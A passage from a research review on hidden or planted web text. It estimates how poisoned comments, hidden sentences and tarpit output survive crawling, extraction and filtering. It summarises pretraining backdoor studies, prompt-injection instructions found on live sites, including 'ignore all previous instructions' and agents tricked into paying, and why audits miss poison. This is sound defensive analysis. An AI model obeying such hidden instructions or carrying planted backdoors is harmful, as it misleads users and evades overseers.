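| Script | 2 | 0 | No |

Instructions in comments and meta tags could work because the models received the full HTML as well as the visible text. A training pipeline would normally discard comments and meta tags during extraction. Only the transparent block is likely to reach training data, and it accounts for 10 of Llama's 41 successes and 9 of Gemma's 22. The overall success rates are therefore weak evidence about training. They also measure whether a model obeys an instruction, which is different from learning from a text.

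*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small informal test that is more useful for studying extraction. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants. Five were hidden: in an HTML comment, under `display: none`, in white text on white, in alt text, and in a one-pixel element that screen readers skip. The sixth was a visible note. Saxton then asked the AI system on his home network about the bins in three ways.

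The comment and the alt text did not reach the model. The other four instructions, three of them hidden, reached it as ordinary page text alongside the collection days. One was to say that a £52 subscription was free. In all three runs, the model gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and followed none of them.

This test used one page and one person's set-up, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Resiliparse's guide shows alt text in the output, so another tool might have let five instructions through. The extraction result is still relevant to training, because a tool that ignores stylesheets will pass on white text whether the next step is a chatbot or a training set. Saxton's model could treat an instruction on the page as suspicious when answering a question, but this doesn't carry over to training in the same way, because a model in training learns to predict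 the text, whatever it says.

Extraction also makes models more likely to follow hidden instructions at inference time. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found on real sites and gave 13 models the pages in four formats to summarise, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the hidden instruction in 3.9% of runs when they got plain text from Beautiful Soup, in 1.1% when they got the HTML, and in 0.2% when they got the server's raw response. Small models followed it in 8% of the plain-text runs. The likely reason is that HTML indicates which text is hidden, while plain text does not.

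Two things complicate this comparison, in opposite directions. Long HTML often exceeded what the models could take in, and a fifth of those runs ended in errors, so part of the apparent resistance came from failed runs. Stripping a page to plain text removes comments and headers. If some of the 100 instructions were there, the models never received them as plain text, and the rate for the instructions they did receive would be higher than 3.9%.

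Losing these cues also matters for training, since training text is plain text too. A model could in principle learn from raw HTML that sentences under `display: none` are a different sort of text, but extraction removes the markup it would need. The 3.9% figure doesn't apply to training, because it measures how often a finished model obeyed a command, and a model doesn't obey commands in the text it trains on.

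*Web Intellectual Property at Risk* (2025) proposes that writers add text to a page's HTML that visitors can't see but search-enabled models can read, to stop those models from reusing the content in their answers. Like ExpShield, the method doesn't depend on the AI company's cooperation, but it acts when a model reads the page and doesn't directly affect what models learn in training.

### Hidden instructions on live sites

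Khodayari and colleagues also made the best measurement of what people have actually hidden for AI systems to find. They confirmed such text on about eight pages per million addresses in Common Crawl. These pages belonged to only 285 hosts, and much of the text was copied. Across all their sources, which included two search services for internet-connected machines, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. The most common was an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers.

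More than half the instructions were meant to make an AI system produce garbage or to disrupt it in some other way. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, some with lines such as "Do not train on this content", and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Around 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person. Some instructions had more than one purpose, so these counts overlap.

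Most of this text was in headers, comments and similar places, so an extractor would drop it. The remaining 4,608 instructions were in ordinary HTML elements. Khodayari and colleagues tried to load the pages containing them in a browser in January 2026. They could no longer find 1,583 and could not reach the pages for another 86. Of the rest, they classified 2,703 as hidden and 236 as visible.

Their definition of hidden text was broad. It included text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the usual accessibility minimum, though plenty of text just under that ratio is readable. It also included text outside the visible part of the window, which may cover some text that a visitor could scroll to. The true share of hidden text is therefore probably lower than these figures suggest.

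Extractors that check for hidden text mostly look for `display: none` and `visibility: hidden`. Those two rules together applied to only 281 of the instructions, while low contrast applied to 2,397. On this evidence, a tool could apply such checks perfectly and still keep most of the hidden instructions.

Of the pages with a copy in the Internet Archive from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction at that time. Such a page can appear in several crawls, which gives its hidden text several chances to enter a training set. Only 1.8% of the instructions in Common Crawl were in comments or similar contributions by ordinary users.

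*AI threats in the wild*, a 2026 Google blog post, also describes a scan of Common Crawl. Most of the initial matches were harmless pages, such as articles explaining prompt injection. After filtering, the researchers found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, requests to keep AI systems away, and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the post gives no totals, so the rise may be from a very small number.

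Reports from security companies describe more serious individual cases. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises research by the security firm Zscaler on two live campaigns that put instructions in off-screen text and in structured data. One used fake software documentation to tell coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. When Zscaler tested the page on an agent running 26 different models, four made the payment. Two campaigns are too few to show how common such pages are, and Zscaler again tested finished models.

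None of these studies of live sites checked whether the hidden text had reached a training set or changed a model. Both scans of Common Crawl looked only for phrases typical of instructions to AI systems, so neither would have counted a hidden sentence that simply states something false, like the one about the library's giraffe.

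## Whether planted text reaches the training set and changes the model

The most complete estimate of how often planted text reaches a training set is for reader comments, which visitors can see. Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. It treats the inclusion probability as a product of three factors:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can put text on a given page. P(captured) is the chance that the text is still there after crawling and extraction, and P(not filtered) is the chance that the extracted page then passes the filters. The second and third factors apply only to pages that got through the step before. For comments, the figures are 0.034, 0.719 and 0.055:

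0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

If someone tried to comment on every page in Common Crawl, the comment would end up in the finished training set from about 0.13% of the pages, or one in 740. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 0.15%.

### Where the three figures come from

For the first factor, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for code typical of comment systems and found it on 3.4% of them. A stranger could post on only some of those pages. In a separate, larger count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) had a form that needed no account. If an attacker could use only such pages, and they were otherwise like the rest, the product would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Even that may be too high, because a site's server can block automated posts without any sign in the HTML.

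To study the second factor without posting on real sites, the researchers took archived pages, replaced existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and ran Resiliparse on the result. The extracted text contained 71.9% of the planted comments. They also posted test comments on private sites they had set up with WordPress, which runs 85% of the pages with comments. Those comments appeared in the static and rendered copies of the page and in the extracted text.

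The third factor combines the pass rates of Dolma 3's filters. Simple rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder, which gives 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055. The first two steps together kept 11.6% of the pages. This is plausible because *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the models Dolma 3 was built for, describes similar steps that kept 15.4% of web documents (38.8 billion of 252.6 billion).

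Duplicate removal made no difference in HalfLife, but its sample came from a single crawl. Dolma 3 draws on 104 crawls, which often contain the same page, and removing duplicates cut its web documents by another 75%. An attacker therefore can't count each new crawl of a page as another poisoned document. Dolma 3's builders keep the most recent of several near-identical copies, so a copy with a newly posted comment could replace an earlier clean one. A comment could also disappear from the dataset if a moderator deletes it before a later crawl.

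The filters judge whole pages, so the wording of the comment made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the pass rate did not rise significantly.

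All these figures come from one public pipeline and one public crawl. Graf and colleagues point out that large AI companies may use different crawlers and filters.

### Attempts needed, and the comparison with Wikipedia

An attacker who wants n poisoned documents and has an inclusion probability of p must try about n/p pages. For 250 documents, the attacker would need 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages chosen at random. Only about 6,300 of those would have comments, so most attempts would end quickly because there would be nowhere to post. At the stricter figure of 0.03%, the attacker would need about 820,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider that many feasible with automated posting.

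They also compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The Wikipedia figure comes from the *Olmo 3* report, which counts 6.67 million Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents in a pool of 9.97 billion. By this comparison, comments seem to give attackers more opportunity to plant text than Wikipedia, which earlier poisoning research targeted.

The two percentages have different denominators, however. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, nearly all of which the pipeline discards, while the 0.067% is a share of documents that had already passed most of the pipeline. As a share of the finished dataset, the poisoned pages would come to more than 0.13%. But to reach that level, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it, which is about 75 million pages (3.4% of a crawl of 2.2 billion). The number of attempts per poisoned document is a better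 guide to what one attacker could do.

### The same factors for unseen text

HalfLife's three factors would each change if the Elm Street Library's webmaster, rather than a visitor, planted the sentence about the giraffe and hid it from view. Nobody has measured the factors for this case.

The first factor becomes 1 because the webmaster can edit the page. The limit is now the number of pages, since the webmaster has only the library's own, while someone who posts comments can use thousands of unrelated sites.

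HalfLife's sample came from an existing crawl, so HalfLife also assumes that the crawler fetches the page. That is reasonable for someone choosing among well-known pages with comments, but not for someone using a new or obscure site. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) explain in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that Common Crawl chooses two to three billion addresses for each crawl, using limits per host and a ranking based on links between sites.

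In their simplest model, each crawl takes a random fraction c of all addresses. It follows that a page that stays online for n crawls has this chance of being fetched at least once:

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

A webmaster's hidden sentence therefore has more chances to be crawled than a comment does, since it can stay in place for years, while a moderator may delete a comment within hours. But Paris and colleagues found that the simple model doesn't fit the data. A better model has a core of well-linked addresses that every crawl includes and a changing outer group that crawls include less often. A site that few others link to would probably belong to the outer group and have a lower c.

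The second factor depends on the hiding method and the extractor. It would be close to zero for an HTML comment. For a sentence that an external stylesheet hides inside an article, it could be higher than the 0.719 for reader comments, because main-content extractors remove some reader comment sections as clutter.

The third factor would probably rise above 0.055, which is an average over pages in many languages and of very uneven quality. The webmaster, unlike a comment's author, can write the whole page in good English. But the hidden text counts towards the page's length, repetition and quality scores, so a long or strange passage could make an otherwise acceptable page fail.

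The outcomes for a site owner's pages are also less independent than those for comments on separate sites. A single blocklist entry, or a page template that the extractor handles badly, can remove every page of the library's site. Li and colleagues found that on some domains nearly all the surviving pages came from one extractor. If 1,000 pages each have the same probability of inclusion, the expected number included is the same whether they belong to one site or to 1,000, but with one site the result is more likely to be nearly all or nearly none.

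### Why programmatic advertisements do not get through

Graf and colleagues applied HalfLife to programmatic advertisements, which automated auctions place on a page as it loads, and found that the second factor was effectively zero. Anyone can buy these advertisements to try to put text on other people's pages, and the site's owner doesn't approve each one.

The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. In the static HTML, 92.9% of the slots were empty containers that a script would fill later. Almost all the rest showed signs of advertising code that the researchers could not classify, and 0.15% were image banners. None of the slots contained a text advertisement.

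Rendering the pages hardly helped. The researchers loaded 10,000 of them in an automated browser, waited for the ad auctions and scrolled down to trigger more slots. About three-quarters of the slots then held an embedded frame from another site, and browsers block the host page's code from reading the text inside such a frame. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but none of it was written by advertisers. Two-thirds of it was topic suggestions that Google generates when no advertisement fills the slot, and the rest was stray code.

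Visitors therefore see the advertisement, but the training text does not include it. This result doesn't cover sponsored articles that a publisher puts into its own pages. One example is the bank's sponsored copy, which a news publisher sent only to AI crawlers as ordinary page text.

### Text that sites already serve to crawlers

Some website operators deliberately feed generated text to AI crawlers. A tarpit serves a crawler an endless maze of linked pages to waste its time. Nepenthes and Iocaine, both released in January 2025, are well-known examples. Poison Fountain, a service launched in December 2025, supplies text and code that look normal but contain errors. An operator can forward crawler requests to such a tool and serve ordinary visitors the normal site, which is a form of cloaking.

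Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, looked for the output of these tools in Common Crawl. They found eight addresses that people on Reddit had named as serving it, and checked the archived pages from each. In the six crawls from January to June 2026, three of the addresses had left 564 distinct documents:

| Source | Times captured | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
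| A blogger's own tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |

The other five sites show how easily planted text can fail at the first steps. One blocked AI crawlers, one built its text with a script, one returned only a "too many requests" error, one served ordinary blog posts, and one was missing from Common Crawl. The total of 564 also excludes 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post had named those sites.

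Anyone could visit the three addresses in the table, which belonged to the tools' developers. Visitors would have seen the generated text, so these documents are not strictly unseen text. But they show that a page owner can get large amounts of nonsense into the archive without special access.

One Nepenthes page reached FineWeb, a released training set. Zhang and colleagues searched two of the crawls behind FineWeb, which contributed more than 443 million documents, and found the page, with phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch". Its timestamp matched that of the Common Crawl copy to the second. FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with a confidence of 0.985.

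The two crawls contained 36 Nepenthes pages. When the researchers ran archived Nepenthes pages through their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% survived. At that rate, about one of the 36 would survive. A single page is weak confirmation, but this is the only case here where anyone has checked a calculated survival rate against a real training set.

#### Survival depends on the pipeline

The researchers also ran larger samples of each tool's output through reconstructions of three text pipelines. The table gives the share that survived every step:

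| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain, text only | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating old books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The same Poison Fountain text was about 500 times as likely to survive C4's pipeline as DCLM's, which is a strong reason not to apply HalfLife's 0.055 to other training sets. The text also survived FineWeb's and C4's pipelines more often than ordinary pages did, mainly because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. Among pages that passed the language filter, 33.2% survived FineWeb's pipeline and 46.8% survived C4's.

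None of the pipelines removed Poison Fountain's text for its errors. One rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97% of the text removals, and it removed real technical manuals even more often. Three researchers read a sample of 322 text and code documents and found at least one error in 68.0% of them, such as a baseball report about the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. Poison Fountain's code passed the filters of StarCoder2, a model for programming, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code. That result applies only if somebody uploads the faulty code to public repositories, because StarCoder2's builders did not collect code from web pages.

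Small formatting changes also had large effects on survival, even when they made the text no more meaningful, so a survival rate measured with one format may not hold for another. Zhang and colleagues also tested three sets of poisoned examples from earlier research, and each passed the filters at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of its clean counterpart's. Graf and colleagues found that planted and natural comments also passed at similar rates.

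#### Extraction decides what the filters receive

Iocaine pages contain a title, some metadata and many links, but no article. Trafilatura, which FineWeb's pipeline uses, found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 such pages, so the pipeline dropped them at extraction. Resiliparse kept the link text, about 1,050 characters on a typical page, and the full-page conversion used for C4 kept about 1,280. Later filters removed almost all of this text. Nepenthes pages contain paragraphs, and all three tools extracted similar amounts of text from them.

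Measuring a page's perplexity before extraction can give a misleading result. Predictable text has low perplexity, and HTML tags are very predictable, so a page of nonsense can have an ordinary score if its tags are included. When Zhang and colleagues removed the tags, the median perplexity of the tarpit pages roughly doubled, and the share of book-based Nepenthes pages that passed their perplexity filter fell from 68.1% to 1.2%. The published pipelines they reconstructed do not use a perplexity filter, so this change doesn't affect the survival rates in the table.

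#### What tarpit text could do to a model

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this text. Most tarpit output makes no particular claim, so the most likely harm is a slight general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured that kind of harm by corrupting a fraction ε of the training text and comparing the resulting model with a clean one. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

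Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. Since a is positive, the harm shrinks towards zero as the corrupted fraction does. Halder and colleagues used much larger fractions than studies of targeted attacks do, so applying the formula to a few hundred pages among billions is an extrapolation. The result still suggests the tarpit pages found so far would have no noticeable effect on general quality. An attacker needs far less text to make one specific change than to lower general quality.

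### How few documents can plant a backdoor

The working figure of 250 documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents created a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

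The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's success therefore depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data. One likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to counteract what the model learns about it.

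The figure may not apply to hidden sentences, because the poisoned documents in this experiment were much longer. They averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments in HalfLife averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. Nobody has tested whether 250 comments or 250 hidden sentences would be enough. A site's owner could hide a longer passage without putting visitors off, but it might not pass the filters.

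Producing gibberish is also easy to learn, and nothing in the clean data counteracts it. A false claim, like a false caption, has to outweigh the other training text about its subject. The giraffe claim might therefore need fewer documents than a claim about a famous company, but no experiment has measured this.

The amount of training also differs. Souly and colleagues mostly used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common recommendation for using computing power efficiently, and went up to 40 for the two smaller models. Developers now often train for much longer. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, about 850 per parameter. CroissantLLM, trained on about 2,300 tokens per parameter, showed hardly any trace of marker sentences inserted 100 times. Those markers were shorter than the poisoned documents and the test measured something else, so the two results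 don't contradict each other, but they leave open whether 250 documents would be enough in a model trained for that long.

The backdoor can also fade with further training on clean text. This happened slowly in a related test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

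### What remains after instruction tuning

Developers first train a base model to continue text. They then use instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations, to make it answer questions helpfully. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the earliest large test of whether poisoning survives instruction tuning. They poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then tuned the models on clean conversations. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. These attacks made models produce gibberish after a trigger, repeat a confidential prompt after a trigger, or favour one product or false fact over its alternative. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive.

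Graf and colleagues repeated the attack on preferences with comment-like text. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with statements favouring one of two rivals, such as Citroen over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. For each pair of names, they used 40 questions with answers for training and 20 others for testing. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. A clean model scored a little over 50%.

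The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, for two shares of poisoned tokens:

| Parameters | 0.1%, base model | 0.1%, after tuning | 0.001%, base model | 0.001%, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
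| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

At the higher share, the largest base model favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, 19.0 points more than the clean model. After instruction tuning on clean conversations, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 20 test questions for each pair of names, a difference of two or three points is weak evidence of a remaining effect. When the planted text was ordinary prose without question-and-answer labels, the largest model ended up 0.3 points below the clean one.

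At the lower share, the effect on base models grew with model size. The larger models also trained on more text, so the same share meant more poisoned tokens, from about 26,000 for the smallest model to 520,000 for the largest. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the absolute amount of poison matters more than the share. The largest model's total is close to the 420,000 tokens in their 250 documents.

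For the largest model, a 0.1% share is about 52 million tokens, drawn from only 40 questions and answers for each pair of names. If each question and answer is roughly 50 tokens long, each would have appeared about 26,000 times. These figures are shares of tokens, whereas HalfLife's inclusion probability is based on documents. An average web document in Dolma 3's pool has about 840 tokens, so a 50-token comment would make up about 6% of it. If 0.1% of documents each contained one such comment, the poison would be about 0.006% of the tokens.

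#### Evidence that some backdoors persist

Not every kind of poison fades as it did in Graf and colleagues' larger models. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on FineWeb, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. All later training, including instruction tuning and practice on real tasks, used clean data.

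The effect grew with model size. Each agent had 32 tries at each test prompt. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned and the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the smallest model issued the attacker's command at least once on 13.1% of prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. With the other kind, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. In a single run of the largest model with this less effective trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the figure was 1.4%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

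The results may differ because instruction tuning mainly changes behaviour that its examples cover. Ordinary conversations include many comparisons and recommendations, which could weaken a planted preference, and safety examples contradict a backdoor for harmful requests. Neither kind of example pairs a secret trigger with a normal response, so tuning may leave other backdoors in place. But this doesn't explain why Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that planted preferences also survived tuning in models larger than Graf and colleagues' largest.

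In all four studies, as in the experiments with false captions, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data, so the success rates don't account for the chance that a crawler, extractor or filter would have kept it out.

### Planted claims in rewritten text

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in a cleaner style before training on them. To test what this does to planted text, Graf and colleagues added one of four kinds of poison to pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

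Plain claims that one thing is better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2%, and word-for-word repetitions of a question in 1.0%. With the poison for harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger, which the backdoor depends on, survived in only 6.7%.

Rewriting therefore removes most of the artificial triggers that Graf and colleagues tested but keeps about two-thirds of ordinary false statements. For example, a rewritten page might still say that the library owns a giraffe. If a developer rewrites every page, this step adds a fourth factor to HalfLife. With a factor of 0.653, the inclusion probability for a claim in a reader comment would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09%.

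## What a review of rendered pages misses

A person might still notice planted text that has passed every filter. The fourth premise of the poisoning claim, that reviewers look at pages in a browser and so don't see hidden text, is true of some reviewers. Others read the extracted text, where a hidden sentence looks like any other. The table lists the main kinds of check and what would happen in each to the sentence "The library owns a giraffe" if a style rule hid it on the page.

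| Check | What the person looks at | What happens to the hidden sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading samples of a dataset | Extracted text | It is as readable as the rest |
| Searching or counting across a dataset | Extracted text, through a program's results | It turns up if it matches the search or repeats often enough |
| Approving or blocking a whole site | The site's address, or its pages in a browser | It plays no part in the decision |
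| Moderation by a site's staff and readers | The displayed page, and sometimes the code for staff | Readers cannot report it |
| Opening the address of a suspicious document | The live page in a browser | The page seems not to contain it |
| Marking main content to test extractors | Apparently the displayed page | It depends on how the annotator marks the text around it |

### Reading samples of extracted text

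Published audits of web datasets have mostly used extracted text. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to judge five multilingual collections, including OSCAR and mC4, which both come from Common Crawl. The volunteers read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language parts, and 15 of those parts contained no correct sentences. A sample of 100 lines is enough to find faults that common, since even if only 5% of lines are bad, it has a 99.4% chance of including at least one.

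A volunteer who saw the sentence "The library owns a giraffe" would probably have passed it, though. The volunteers sorted lines into correct text, text in the wrong language and material that was not language, and they flagged offensive or pornographic content. They were told to accept a natural sentence of about five words or more as correct, and this one has five. Nobody asked them whether the sentences were true, and they could hardly have checked lines from hundreds of unrelated sites.

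*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of the 365 million documents in C4, done mostly with programs. The researchers counted which sites supplied the most text (Google's patent site came first), looked for machine translation and copies of test questions, and examined what the filters had removed. They read documents by hand to answer a narrower question, whether a list of banned words had removed harmless pages. In a random sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

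The people who build datasets also read some of their output. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, chose Trafilatura partly because "visual inspection of the results" showed that it left less boilerplate and menu text than other tools. They compared text by eye again when removing duplicates across all crawls made their models worse than expected. In an old crawl, the 10% of text they had kept contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text than the 90% they had removed. They give no sample size for either comparison. According to Li and colleagues, the builders of DCLM and Nemotron-CC also relied on this kind of inspection to choose their extractors.

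In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), Penedo, Malartic and colleagues describe a filter they designed after looking through extracted text by hand. It deletes leftover lines such as "3 likes" and navigation button labels, and drops the whole document if those lines make up more than 5% of it.

These readers read the right text, and the faults they found were easy to recognise and occurred on a large share of pages. A well-written false sentence on a few hundred pages is harder to recognise and rarer.

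### The chance of drawing a poisoned document

Auditors who read extracted text can see sentences that a web page hides from its visitors. But they can read only a tiny part of a modern dataset, so they would probably miss any given sentence whether or not visitors could see it.

Suppose that a dataset of N documents contains k poisoned ones and that an auditor reads n documents at random. The chance that at least one of them is poisoned is

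1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If k is 250 and the dataset has a billion documents, k/N is 0.00000025, and an auditor who reads 10,000 documents has about a 0.25% chance of drawing a poisoned one. Setting the expression to one half and solving for n shows that an even chance requires reading about 0.693 × N/k documents, or about 2.8 million. At one minute per document, that would take one person about 46,000 hours, or roughly 26 years of full-time work.

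The table repeats the calculation for two real collections, with document counts from Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*:

| Dataset | Documents | Chance of drawing a poisoned one in 10,000 | Documents to read for an even chance | Documents to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 365 million | 0.68% | 1.0 million | 4.4 million |
| Invented example | 1 billion | 0.25% | 2.8 million | 12 million |
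| English part of mC4 | 3.9 billion | 0.06% | 10.9 million | 47 million |

Real audits have been much smaller than 10,000 documents. The volunteers working with Kreutzer and colleagues read 5,314 of mC4's 8.5 billion sentences. If 250 of the 8.5 billion had been planted, the chance of a random sample that size including at least one would have been about 0.016%, or one in 6,400.

The calculation also overstates the auditor's chance of finding a poisoned document, because it assumes that the auditor will recognise every one drawn. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs to review twice as many documents for an even chance of finding one. A plausible claim that one product is better than another is harder to recognise as poisoning than a string of gibberish.

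Sampling domains instead of documents would help little if all the poison were on one domain. C4's documents come from 15.7 million domains, so an auditor who looked at one document from each of 10,000 domains would have a 0.06% chance of reaching the attacker's.

The limit applies to people reading at random. Programs can go through every document, and people can then read what the programs pick out.

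### Searching a whole dataset

Elazar and colleagues built tools that count and search the full text of a dataset, and applied them to ten datasets, including C4, OSCAR and The Pile. They listed the most frequent sequences of words, compared document hashes to find exact duplicates, and looked for document lengths that occurred suspiciously often. By checking these lengths, they found groups of pages in C4 generated from templates, some of them made of shuffled keywords, probably to attract search engines.

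Some of the text in OSCAR is almost certainly hidden from most visitors. Exactly the same notice, which begins "JavaScript is disabled" and asks visitors to turn it on, makes up the entire text of 989,919 documents. Another 786,678 consist of a similar notice. Such notices are normally in noscript blocks, which most visitors never see. Both were among the five most common documents in the dataset, so nobody had to open a browser to find them.

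A document planted 250 times would stand out in a list of the most repeated documents for some datasets but not others. In the English part of mC4, the most repeated document occurs 154 times, so 250 copies would top the list. In OSCAR, the fifth most repeated document occurs 673,136 times, so 250 copies would be far down. Many pipelines also remove exact duplicates before anyone compiles such a list. If the planted sentence is on 250 otherwise different pages, the pages are not duplicates, and only a count of word sequences could reveal the repetition. But the most common ten-token sequences in C4, mostly rows of punctuation, occur millions of times.

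A search is much more powerful when the auditor already suspects something. Suppose a library's staff hear a chatbot mention the library's giraffe. A search for documents containing both "library" and "giraffe" might return 10,000 results, including all 250 poisoned ones. An auditor who read 100 of those results at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. Elazar and colleagues also searched first when they counted phone numbers and email addresses. A program found the candidates, then people checked 100 random examples from each dataset to estimate how many were real.

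Hiding a sentence on the page doesn't hide it from a search like this. But it makes the sentence harder to see for ordinary visitors before the crawl and for anyone who returns to the page to investigate after the search.

### Site lists, moderators and readers

Many pipelines reject whole sites before extracting any text. The RefinedWeb pipeline uses a combined blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score based on words in the page's address, both aimed at pornography, gambling, fraud and similar material. Penedo and colleagues wanted trillions of tokens and deliberately avoided labour-intensive human selection. A small team could not visit 4.6 million sites, and the address score does not use anything on the page itself.

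Other projects have people choose which sites to include. A reviewer who does this by browsing sees only the rendered pages, so hidden text cannot affect the decision. The Elm Street Library's site would look like an ideal source because it belongs to a real institution, has correct spelling and offers useful information. Approval would cover every page of the site, including any text that the reviewer never saw and any that the webmaster added later. Visible false statements can get in too, since a reviewer is unlikely to read more than a few pages, but someone else might read those statements and complain.

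The main effect of hiding text on a web page is that readers can't catch its errors. A popular page may have thousands of readers, and some know its subject better than any dataset auditor would. If the book sale page openly stated that the library owned a giraffe, a visitor might ask the staff about it, and they would correct the page, perhaps before a crawler arrived. Visitors can't see the sentence under `display: none`, so they can't question it. Hiding the sentence matters less for dataset audits, because an auditor drawing random documents from a billion would almost certainly have missed it anyway.

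That loss is hard to measure. Readers overlook errors or don't report them, and some pages have hardly any readers. Many of the pages on which Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to AI systems had carried one for at least a year. Nobody may have noticed them, but site operators had placed most of the instructions themselves, so there was often nobody with a reason to remove them.

A site's staff are more likely than its readers to find hidden text, because they may open the page in an editor that shows its code or go through a record of changes. This helps against an intruder or a careless contractor, but not when the person who hid the text runs the site.

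Reader comments normally remain open to this kind of check, unless their authors use invisible characters.

### Going back to the page

A natural way to check an odd line in a dataset is to find out where it came from. Kreutzer and colleagues recommended that volunteers who did not know the language of a sentence search the web for it, open the page it came from, and look for clues such as a language code in the address. This works well for identifying a language because the rest of the page is usually in the same language as the sentence.

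Reviewing rendered pages works badly for hidden text. Suppose an auditor finds "The library owns a giraffe" in a dataset and opens the source, a book sale page. The page announces a sale on Saturday and shows nothing about a giraffe. The browser's find command doesn't help, because it skips text under `display: none`. There are several innocent explanations. The library may have corrected the page since the crawl, as sites often do, or the extraction software may have mixed up two pages. The auditor may well dismiss the finding, even though it was correct and the sentence is still in the page's code.

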